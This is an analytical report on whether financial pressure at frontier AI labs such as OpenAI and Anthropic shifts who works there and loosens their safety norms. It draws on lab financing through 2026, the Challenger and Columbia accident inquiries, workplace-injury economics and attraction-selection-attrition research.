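# How financial pressure changes who works at AI labs, and what that does to their safety culture

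## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. According to *Leading AI companies*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, there are only "a handful" of them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe. They also need enormous sums of money, and one worry is that this need slowly changes who works there, and so how much risk the companies will take.

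### Why training takes other people's money

Most of the cost is computing power ("compute"), and most of a lab's research compute goes to work that customers never see. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. A lab therefore pays for a long period of research before it has a model to sell, and it usually starts research on the next model before the last one has earned back its cost.

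Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training, and $4.5 billion in revenue. Investors covered the difference. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost the company close to $10 billion between July and September 2026; in all of 2023 it spent $433 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is triple its 2025 budget. Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on advertising profits, so their managers mainly have to justify the spending rather than raise the money.

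In this report, financial pressure means any need to raise, earn or justify money that makes delay or caution costly to the company. A lab with plenty of cash can still be under this pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing, reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Anthropic also had roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, or about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. A company in that position can easily pay this year's bills and still badly need its revenue to grow next year.

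### Five premises

The claim that money ruins the safety culture contains five separate statements, though people tend to present it as one. Any of the five could be false.

1. Frontier labs are under financial pressure.
2. That pressure changes who applies to them, whom they hire and who leaves.
3. Those flows lower the share of cautious staff, or their influence.
4. A workforce with a different mix of people ends up with different safety norms.
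5. Different norms change what the company does: what it trains, how long it tests, when it releases.

The spending figures go most of the way towards establishing the pressure. They do nothing for the other four.

A lab under financial pressure might hire five hundred salespeople who care about risk as much as its researchers do, which would change the mix of people joining but not the lab's level of caution. If a lab kept all its cautious employees but hired many less cautious people, the cautious employees' share of the workforce could still fall. Organisational researchers would call this dilution.

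The third premise includes influence because the number of cautious employees can mislead in both directions. One lab might have only one cautious employee in fifty, but one who can stop a release, while another might have a cautious half of its staff, none of whom can. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside an organisation can stop the training or deployment of a system. They don't count the power to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish a concern. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) likewise list safety review without a veto among the hazards in AI development.

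Organisational psychologists have long argued that the people in an organisation shape its norms. In 1987, Benjamin Schneider wrote that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior", a line quoted at the start of Jackson and Chung's chapter *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008). Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition cycle describes how organisations end up with similar people through who applies, who gets hired and who leaves. Calling these attributes "fundamental" leaves little room for budgets, rules or bosses. The claim about AI labs needs only a weaker premise, that the mix of people makes some real difference to norms when everything else stays fixed.

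A company's conduct can also differ from its employees' norms. If a law or contract fixes the length of testing, the company will run the tests even though staff may grow careless about them. A chief executive can order an early release even if nearly all employees think it is wrong.

### Culture, climate and norms

The phrase "safety culture" formally entered the literature after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and Bisbey et al. (2019) still call it "elusive". In *Safety Climate in Organizations*, Griffin and Curcuruto (2016) usefully distinguish it from safety climate. Safety culture consists of the underlying assumptions and values that guide behaviour, many of which people do not consciously examine. In a lab, the important assumptions are about how much safety matters and who may stop work for it. Safety climate consists of employees' shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures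 and practices, which is roughly what they report in a survey about the priority safety really gets. A survey records these perceptions at one point in time, not the assumptions beneath them. Griffin and Curcuruto complain that many studies of "culture" use climate questionnaires, so a company that announces a good safety culture score may have measured only its climate.

A safety norm is narrower than either. It is an unwritten rule about conduct, such as whether an unfinished test delays a launch.

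Suppose a lab has a written rule that no model ships until the team has finished testing whether it helps people build biological weapons. Everyone knows that the head of product will waive the rule if the test runs late, because that happened at the last four launches. The norm in this lab is that unfinished tests do not delay launches, despite the written rule. The climate is harder to guess, because some employees will tell a survey that safety comes second, while others have seen a signed form each time and will sincerely report that they work for a careful company. The culture is whatever makes the waiver feel reasonable to the people involved, perhaps a shared assumption that earlier launches went fine and that anyone who wants to wait must explain why.

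NASA had a rule of this kind. In July 1985, after engineers found erosion in the seals of a booster joint, the agency put a launch constraint on subsequent shuttle flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the manager of the booster project had waived it six times in a row before the flight that killed Challenger's crew in January 1986. Unlike in the invented case, senior shuttle officials knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers when they reviewed the flight. So a norm can exist in just one office, and averaging survey answers across the whole organisation would hide it.

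Outsiders mostly see a lab's written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published commitments on risk culture and gives Anthropic 90%, xAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. Anthropic's score rests partly on an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy and a promise to protect those who use it. Both are good to have in writing, but the score would be the same whether staff used the channel every month or were too afraid to use it. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something a company can install, like an operating system, and a published framework makes that mistake easy to make.

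### Who counts as cautious

In this claim, cautious staff are employees in any role who would accept a real commercial loss to lower a risk. That loss might be a missed launch date, a lost contract or a fall in the value of their own shares.

This definition leaves open whether their worries are correct. It also makes caution a matter of degree. Almost anyone would delay a launch by a day over a serious doubt, but far fewer would delay it by three months, so a statement about "the share of cautious staff" means little until somebody specifies how long a delay those staff would accept.

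Job title is the tempting substitute, since titles are public and willingness to pay is not. Consider a safety researcher who has reviewed nine releases and approved all nine. The reports are thorough, each ends with a list of open concerns, and no concern has ever moved a date. Now consider a product engineer with no safety duties who discovers, the evening before a launch, that the monitoring system is dropping a tenth of the conversations it should flag. The engineer refuses to ship the build, and the company loses a week and a customer. Anyone counting titles would record one safety employee and one commercial employee, and would have the two people the wrong way round. (Probably. All nine releases may have deserved approval, and the test of the researcher is what would have happened with a tenth that did not.)

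Both characters have real counterparts. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) described safety personnel who "did not speak up" and so could not provide the checks and balances that were their job. Kroll and colleagues discuss a related figure, the "official dissident", whom an organisation appoints to criticise. In experiments, devil's advocates have limited effect when their dissent is not authentic or when colleagues see it as a procedural exercise.

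*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells how engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for Challenger's boosters, argued against the launch the night before and were overruled by managers. The engineers were cautious but lacked the influence to stop the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 because he thought the AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, so any tally by job would have counted him as a capabilities researcher. Toyota gives its production-line workers the influence that the Thiokol engineers lacked. Any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord and stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it.

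Job titles give some information about employees' psychology. Jackson and Chung note that demographic traits correlate only weakly with psychological ones, but that personality and values correlate with people's choice of occupation. People on a safety team are probably more cautious than people on a sales team, so a fall in the safety team's share of the workforce is some evidence that the workforce has become less cautious. That evidence is weaker the more the company fills the team with people who want any job at a famous lab.

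### The same people under a deadline

In a rival account, financial pressure affects safety culture directly, through deadlines and budgets, without changing who works at the lab. For example, a team that runs all its tests when it has six weeks would run only a third of them if it had two, and file the rest as follow-up work.

Barkett and colleagues apply a version of this to AI labs. They borrow it from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the Challenger disaster introduced the term "normalization of deviance". Under schedule pressure, a safety check looks like friction, so someone allows a small departure from the rule. When nothing bad happens, people take that as evidence that the departure was safe, and they approve the next one more easily. After enough rounds, the burden of proof reverses. At NASA, engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but eventually anyone who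 wanted to stop it had to show that it was unsafe. The people who made these decisions were competent and believed what they said. Kroll and colleagues give a cruder example, in which the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost it in an accident.

Barkett and colleagues contrast their account with the "amoral calculator", the manager who knowingly trades safety for profit. The claim about staffing can also hold without such a manager, because new recruits may honestly believe that the old tests were excessive. Showing that everyone at a lab acts in good faith therefore would not help decide between Barkett and colleagues' account and the staffing claim.

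A thought experiment better separates the effect of the staff from the effect of the deadlines. Suppose a lab no longer delays launches when tests are unfinished. Overnight, every employee is replaced by someone as cautious as the staff of five years ago, while the launch dates, budgets and approval rules stay the same. If launches start slipping again, the change in staff mattered. If the new employees are signing waivers for unfinished tests within months, the deadlines were responsible. Now suppose the same lab keeps its original employees but has no deadlines, because a donor guarantees ten years of costs and competitors agree to wait. If the waivers stop, these employees were willing to be careful all along. If the waivers continue, the staff has changed in a way that money alone will not fix.

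The same point fits in one line. Let $N$ be how strictly a lab keeps its safety norms, $P$ the financial pressure on it and $C$ the mix of its staff, which itself depends on pressure. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dP} = \frac{\partial N}{\partial P} + \frac{\partial N}{\partial C}\cdot\frac{dC}{dP}$$

The term $\partial N/\partial P$ is the effect of pressure on norms with the staff held fixed, which is the rival account. The product is the effect of pressure through changes in staff. In it, $dC/dP$ covers the premises about hiring, leaving and the share of cautious people, and $\partial N/\partial C$ is the premise that a changed workforce changes norms. If either factor is zero, the product is zero. Someone who observes only that norms loosened as a lab came under more pressure has measured the sum of the two effects, which is consistent with either account.

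Testing whether pressure directly changes behaviour requires following the same people through a change of schedule. Testing whether it acts by changing who works at a lab requires a workforce that changed while the pressure held roughly steady, or recruits from different years who faced the same deadline. Such comparisons are rare because new funding tends to bring tighter deadlines and a wave of hiring together. Timing helps a little to distinguish the two effects. A deadline can change behaviour within weeks, and the effect should fade when the deadline is gone. The mix of staff takes much longer to shift and stays shifted after the pressure eases, so a lab with that problem could not fix it by relaxing its schedule.

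Even when the staff stay the same, their views can change through socialisation, the process by which employees take on the views and habits of their organisation. After five years of deadlines, they may no longer think as they did. If waivers continue after the deadlines end, the cause could just as easily be long-serving staff who have come to accept the new way of working as new hires who have never known any other.

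NASA accidentally ran something close to the first half of the experiment. In the seventeen years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, a good part of its workforce presumably turned over. Yet the Columbia investigators kept finding parallels with Challenger, and their report, as quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, names "resource constraints" and "schedule pressures" among the organisational causes. This appears to support the rival account, though not cleanly, because the replacements arrived a few at a time and learned the job from the people already there, which could also have preserved the culture without schedule pressure.

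## Kinds of financial pressure and their direct effect on safety

Financial pressure comes in at least four kinds, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, the Columbia investigators blamed both tight budgets and tight schedules. More money would let a manager run a test that the budget didn't cover, but a manager trying to meet a launch date would drop a test that takes too long even if it were free.

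A company is short of cash when its savings and sales cannot pay for the next stage of its work. Debt commits a company to fixed payments whatever its sales, and a long contract for computing power has much the same effect. Investors and analysts price a company on the results they expect, so even a profitable company suffers if it falls short of their expectations. Competition for customers makes delay expensive because buyers can go to a rival instead of waiting.

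Relieving one kind of financial pressure can make another worse. A lab that sells $10 billion of new shares has enough cash for a while, but the buyers paid a price that assumes fast growth. If it borrows the money instead, it must pay interest. Neither choice reduces competition with other labs. Even a charity with a huge endowment would face that competition if it wanted people to use its models rather than somebody else's.

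### The labs' finances up to December 2026

The need for cash changed OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns, because donations could not pay for enough computing power. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, which could halve the round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary and about a quarter of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the terms, so money was not the only influence on the result.

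The next funding round was three times as large. By March 2026, OpenAI was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after raising $122 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An initial public offering (IPO) of its stock looked like the next step. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks around the start of June, both companies warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

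*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in late June that OpenAI might wait in the hope of a higher valuation. In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, and *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) gives safety as the reason. Both motives may be real, but a disappointing price would have led to the same postponement, so the decision is only weak evidence that safety outweighed money.

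Anthropic went ahead and listed on 19 November 2026. It had been valued at $183 billion in December 2025, and by May 2026 its revenue was running at $47 billion a year (Fortune, 2026). On 1 June it submitted a draft listing document, which it said gave it "the option to go public", and on 26 October it published the full document, called an S-1. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which values the company at about $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

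Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the six months for which its S-1 reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, so the loss does not indicate a desperate shortage of cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing instruments. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's rising value had forced it to revalue notes that were effectively already converted into shares. Revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

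By the time it listed, Anthropic had largely escaped the first kind of pressure but faced a great deal of the other three. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, a little below Mowshowitz's estimate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic misses certain payments, it could also be in default on other agreements. If customers left for a year because a rival had a better model, Anthropic would still owe most of its computing bills. A manager who wanted to hold back the next release for three more months of testing would have to explain how to pay them.

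Expectations are another source of pressure. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which Mowshowitz calls "not good growth". The company fell by about 4% on prediction markets, and would have fallen further if traders had not already known that the quarter was poor. Nine days after the listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped towards $1 trillion. At that value, investors who bought in the offering would have lost about a third of their money.

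Shareholders could not vote out Anthropic's managers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This protects a chief executive who delays a launch from angry shareholders, but the delay could still lower the share price, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares.

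Rivalry may be the hardest of the four pressures for any single lab to escape. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt most other measures for slowing development only if the whole industry does. Mills quotes Anthropic's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

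Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams face the other pressures too, even with advertising profits behind them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, and suggests this could end Anthropic's lead. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and its shares fell 11% in a day that month after it forecast even higher spending. xAI raised about $5 billion in debt in mid-2025. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own listing in June. OpenAI is now the only one of the five without publicly traded shares, either its own or a parent's.

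### Debt, cash and injuries at work

The best measurements of how strongly financial pressure affects safety come from ordinary workplaces, because American law makes employers log injuries and economists can compare the logs with company accounts.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the injury logs of 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. They then compared injuries at the same workplace over time, using the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once. When the owner's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points), the workplace had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough that the worker missed a day of work. A workforce of 1,000 people had about 41 injuries a year on average, so the extra debt was associated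 with roughly two more.

Injuries were correlated with a company's debt in the previous two years but not with its debt in later years, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. Their result for cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time.

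A better test uses changes in companies' finances that happen for reasons unrelated to safety. Cohn and Wardlaw found three cases. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with profitable foreign subsidiaries more money to spend. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have large debts falling due. And during the 2000s the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130 before falling back, so companies that owned both oil wells and other businesses had more money for the other businesses when oil prices were high. In each case they compared workplaces owned by affected companies with similar workplaces owned by unaffected ones. Injuries fell when companies had more money and rose when they had less, and in the tax and oil cases the effect was larger at companies with more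 debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changes injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Those figures are extrapolations. The tax windfall and the credit freeze each amounted to less than a third of a standard deviation, and the accompanying changes in injuries were only about 2% to 3%.

The three cases also differ in quality. The oil comparison includes non-oil workplaces from only 19 companies with oil businesses. In the credit-freeze case, injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the freeze. The tax case has a large sample and well-matched groups, but its result loses statistical significance in one version of a stricter check. The three are persuasive together because they affected almost unrelated sets of companies. A hidden difference between companies could explain one result, but to explain all three it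 would have to produce the right pattern each time.

Cohn and Wardlaw favour the explanation that safety spending is easy to postpone. Training and maintenance cost money now, while their benefit is accidents that never happen, which nobody can show to an investor. A company short of cash may therefore turn down safety improvements that would have paid for themselves. In the same data, a one-standard-deviation increase in injuries was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. If the injuries caused even part of that difference, many of these companies were reducing their own value as well as harming their workers.

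Cohn and Wardlaw follow workplaces rather than individual workers, so they measure the direct effect of financial pressure on a fixed staff together with the effect of changes in staff. Companies do cut jobs when cash runs short, and experienced people may leave first. Cohn and Wardlaw also consider the possibility that fast-growing companies have both little spare cash and many new, overworked employees. But the change in injuries appeared within a year or two, and changing what a whole workforce thinks about safety usually takes longer. I would therefore attribute most of the effect to budgets and workloads.

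### Profit forecasts

A lab with $131 billion in hand may have more in common with a company trying to meet a forecast than with a factory that cannot afford a new valve.

Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's shares tend to fall if it misses them. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017) studied whether more workers are injured when companies try to avoid a miss. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, their study covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, with 35,350 observations, each of one workplace in one year. In years when a company only just met or beat the forecast, about one employee in 24 was injured, a rate about 12% higher than the one in 27 at the other companies.

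The injury rate was highest among companies that had narrowly beaten their profit forecasts. Some of the other companies had missed theirs badly, so financial trouble alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers beat the forecasts by raising workloads, speeding up the work and cutting spending on maintenance and training. It is hard to explain the injuries by a change in who works there, since a workforce does not become careless in exactly the years when profit lands just above a forecast. This is the clearest evidence here for the direct effect, although the forecasts were not randomly assigned, and an unusually busy year might produce both the extra profit and the extra injuries.

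The effect was weaker where injuries cost the company more. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower where unions had more presence and 4.8% lower in states with expensive injury insurance. Companies with more government business, which could lose contracts over a bad safety record, also had fewer injuries.

### Does a stock market listing help?

If pressure to meet quarterly earnings forecasts causes injuries, a company should become safer when it leaves the stock market. Consistent with this, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that injury rates fell, and stayed lower, after private equity firms bought listed American companies. A buyout usually adds a lot of debt, so the finding suggests that debt doesn't always make workplaces more dangerous. Escaping the forecasts may have helped more than the extra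 debt hurt. But the new owners may also replace managers and equipment, and either change could reduce injuries on its own.

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang and colleagues, 2022) found that listed companies had fewer injuries than comparable private ones, which seems to be the opposite result. The paper attributes this to outside scrutiny. The media paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and regulators were more likely to make non-routine inspections there and imposed larger penalties for violations. After local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, as we would expect if press coverage had been protecting workers at listed companies.

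Claire Liang says in an interview for Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that listing on the stock market could have made companies either safer or less safe. Listed companies face more pressure for profit and growth, but they can also raise money more easily and disclose more. Reporters and inspectors cannot watch every company, so they concentrate on the visible ones.

The two findings can both be true. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw compare the same companies before and after a particular kind of owner arrives. Liang and colleagues compare listed companies with private companies in general, most of which no private equity firm has bought. A listing brings forecasts and scrutiny together, and the balance between them probably varies from company to company. (It may change the staff as well: Shai Bernstein found this for inventors, and Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found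 less integrity at listed companies.)

I suspect that going public adds less scrutiny for Anthropic than Liang's result implies. A private maker of truck parts can injure people for years before a reporter hears of it, so a listing could greatly increase the attention it gets. Anthropic was already one of the most closely watched private companies in the world. Its listing revealed new information, including contract terms and 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But companies write risk factors for people who might lose money on the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little there about risks to everybody else, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus. Anthropic is still subject to the forecasts that come with any listing.

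### Do careful companies survive?

All of these studies concern pressure on companies that stay in business. Competition could also make an industry less safe by driving safer companies out of business. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell et al., 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safer workplaces were less likely to survive. If the same were true of AI, the industry could become less careful even if no individual lab changed, because careful labs would lose customers to less careful ones.

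This seems to conflict with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that companies with more injuries are worth less. But their sample contains companies large enough to be publicly traded, while an entire state's employers include many small ones that a single bad year could close. A frontier lab is closer in size to the publicly traded companies. The main labs also have rich owners or enormous sums of investors' money, so they would be slow to go out of business. A careful lab is more likely to lose influence over the industry than to go bankrupt.

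Anthropic argues that rivalry can improve safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. This could work for the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank, for example, will pay extra for a model that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less useful to somebody planning an attack on other people.

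### When outsiders bear the harm

That difference is the main reason to be careful in applying the injury studies to AI labs. When a worker is hurt, the employer bears part of the cost through lost working time, insurance and the higher wages that dangerous jobs require. Cohn and Wardlaw put the total at around $99,000 per injury, but say to take the estimate "with a grain of salt". If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients have no contract with the lab, cannot demand higher wages from it as workers can, and may never learn which model the criminal used.

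Insurance might give the lab a reason to protect strangers, as it does for workers in states where injuries cost employers more. But an insurer can only charge for a risk it can cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that pressure to meet earnings forecasts harms safety more where injuries cost the company less. By that reasoning, financial pressure should directly affect safety more at a lab than at a factory, at least for harms to strangers.

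Cohn and Wardlaw review research on whether financial pressure harms people outside a company. Two studies of airlines found more serious accidents at carriers with thinner profit margins. A third study found that trucking companies with lower share values had more violations at roadside inspections, and those trucks endanger other drivers as well as their own. A fourth linked debt to product recalls. Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though their sample was small and a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Together, these studies make it unlikely that financial pressure affects only a company's own workers. The public's position in relation to an AI lab is more like that of drivers who share a road with a badly maintained truck than that of airline passengers, who can choose another airline.

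Findings about these kinds of pressure probably don't apply equally well to AI labs. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, the effect of debt was larger in industries with a lot of physical equipment, about 7.7% instead of 5.6%, and office industries such as computing had few injuries to begin with. A lab's safety work depends less on replacing worn machinery than on researchers' time, computing power that other teams want, and days before a launch. Pressure to meet forecasts and compete with rivals threatens all three, particularly the days before a launch. I therefore expect Caskey and Ozel's result to transfer better than the results about debt, although a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed computing contracts may face pressure to launch on schedule because of those obligations.

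The effect of scrutiny is likely to transfer less well to AI labs. Inspectors and reporters respond to accidents they can see, and about 4% of workers at an ordinary company are injured every year. A lab will hear quickly if its model often reveals private conversations, but if it has been shortening its tests for a rare and terrible failure, it may hear nothing for years. A similar absence of bad news led the shuttle managers to trust their seals.

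The effect is also almost impossible to measure directly because failures are rare. Caskey and Ozel could detect a 12% difference because they had tens of thousands of observations. Suppose a lab averages one serious incident a year, and pressure raises that rate by 12%. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would need more than a thousand years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to be reasonably sure of detecting the increase.

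## The attraction-selection-attrition cycle, its evidence and its arithmetic

Money can loosen a lab's safety norms through its staff only if the mix of people changes. Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) cycle is the best-known account of how that mix forms, but in its original form it predicts nearly the opposite of the worry about AI labs.

### From a founder to a workforce of similar people

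The cycle begins with a founder, who starts an organisation to pursue a particular goal. Schneider thought the choice of goal reflects the founder's character. *Embedding Leader Traits* (Giberson, 2020) quotes a later paper by Schneider and two co-authors, in which they call an organisation's goals an "operationalization of the personality of the organization's founders". For example, someone who opens a hospice probably differed from someone who opens a hedge fund well before either hired anyone.

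The goals then affect who applies. People tend to apply where they expect to find others like themselves (attraction). The founder, and later the managers the founder hired, prefer applicants who resemble the people already there (selection). New employees who find in their first months that they don't fit tend to leave (attrition). The people who remain interview the next applicants, and they also shape how those applicants see the organisation. The staff become more alike with each round, even if nobody's personality changes.

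Schneider took the cycle's driving force from research on friendship and marriage and applied it to employers. *ASA theory* (Billsberry, 2004) reviews some of that research, including experiments in which people liked a stranger more the more attitudes they shared.

Schneider saw the growing similarity as a danger. As Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, summarise the prediction, an organisation full of similar people responds badly to change, stagnates and finally dies unless somebody works against the trend. Schneider still gives people most of the credit and blame: Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, attributes the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes to the different kinds of people in the two companies. (Mergers fail for plenty of reasons, so this illustrates the theory more than it supports it.)

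Suppose the founders start an AI lab because they are afraid of what careless companies will do with the technology. According to the theory, the lab attracts worried people and hires the most worried of them, while people who find the testing tedious leave. It should become more cautious every year, perhaps until it can't compete. For the cycle to make the lab less cautious, something outside has to interfere with it. Financial pressure could do this by leading the lab to offer applicants something other than its mission, to let different people do the hiring, or to change the work so much that people like the founders no longer fit in. The cycle would then preserve the new mix of staff as it had preserved the old one.

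So Schneider's theory is a reason to expect that a cautious lab will resist change, and that a lab that has changed will have trouble changing back. The weight of both predictions depends on how strongly people sort themselves between employers.

### How alike are people who work together?

The first large test, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), used data from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. They had filled in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that places people on four scales, such as extraversion against introversion. Managers from the same organisation resembled one another more than managers from different organisations did. The organisation accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry, according to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, which later repeated the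 test in Europe. About a third of the resemblance was therefore shared across an industry, as when managers at different banks resemble one another.

The European results were much weaker. Among 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 countries, the organisation explained between 0.3% and 4.1% of the variance, depending on the scale. Even at 4%, the spread of scores inside a typical organisation is only about 2% narrower than the spread among managers in general, which is probably too small a difference for an interviewer or colleague to notice. The American and European percentages are not strictly comparable, because the American figure of 24% describes all four scales together and the European figures describe one scale at a time. But a large American study by King and colleagues also produced smaller estimates than the early research had.

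The usual test also has a flaw. It compares organisations' averages, and Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, point out that these can be quite different even when each organisation employs all sorts of people. Bradley-Geist and Landis (2012) make the same criticism in *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*. The European researchers therefore also checked for agreement inside each organisation. They found a statistically significant amount in only 10% to 39% of organisations, again depending on the scale, but in 56% to 68% of countries, even though people rarely choose a country in the way they choose an employer. The comparison is a little unfair to the theory, because agreement is easier to establish in a larger group, and the average country supplied about 90 managers while the average organisation supplied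 about 17.

Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005), in *Embedding Leader Characteristics*, tested the part of the theory about founders. They surveyed the leaders of 32 organisations and 467 of their employees about five personality traits and ten values. The median organisation had 27 employees, and 18 of the leaders had founded theirs. In a fuller account of the study, Giberson correlated each leader's whole profile with the average profile of their staff. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in 29 of the 32 organisations, though it ranged from −0.40 to 0.87.

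The average of 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a leader would match the staff of some other company. Most people probably rate themselves higher on conscientiousness than on, say, a desire for power, so even strangers' profiles would tend to correlate. Comparing one trait at a time avoids this problem, and most of the resemblance then disappears. More agreeable leaders had more agreeable staff, with a correlation of 0.34, but the other four personality traits showed no significant link. Four of the ten values did, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.43, though two of those pass only a lenient test of significance. The leaders also handed out the questionnaires themselves, to employees whose hiring they had influenced, and may have favoured people they got on with.

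Giberson suggests that the results for single traits may be weak because different leaders select for different traits. If one wants agreeable people and another wants ambitious people, no single trait will show up across all 32 organisations. This could well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern of resemblance would then count in its favour.

### Joining, hiring and leaving

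Researchers need to follow a workforce over time to show that its members are becoming more alike and which stage of the cycle is responsible. Oh and colleagues tracked employees' personalities and careers over several years in three South Korean companies (a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical company, according to the Fox School of Business). Personalities within the companies became more similar over time, most of all in extraversion. Selection contributed most to this similarity, while attraction contributed most to the differences between companies. Three companies are weak evidence for the finding about attraction.

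Leaving did not come out as the most important stage in either of Oh and colleagues' comparisons. If the same is true of AI labs, public attention is on the wrong stage. A resignation letter can make the news, but people outside a lab don't see who never applies or who fails an interview.

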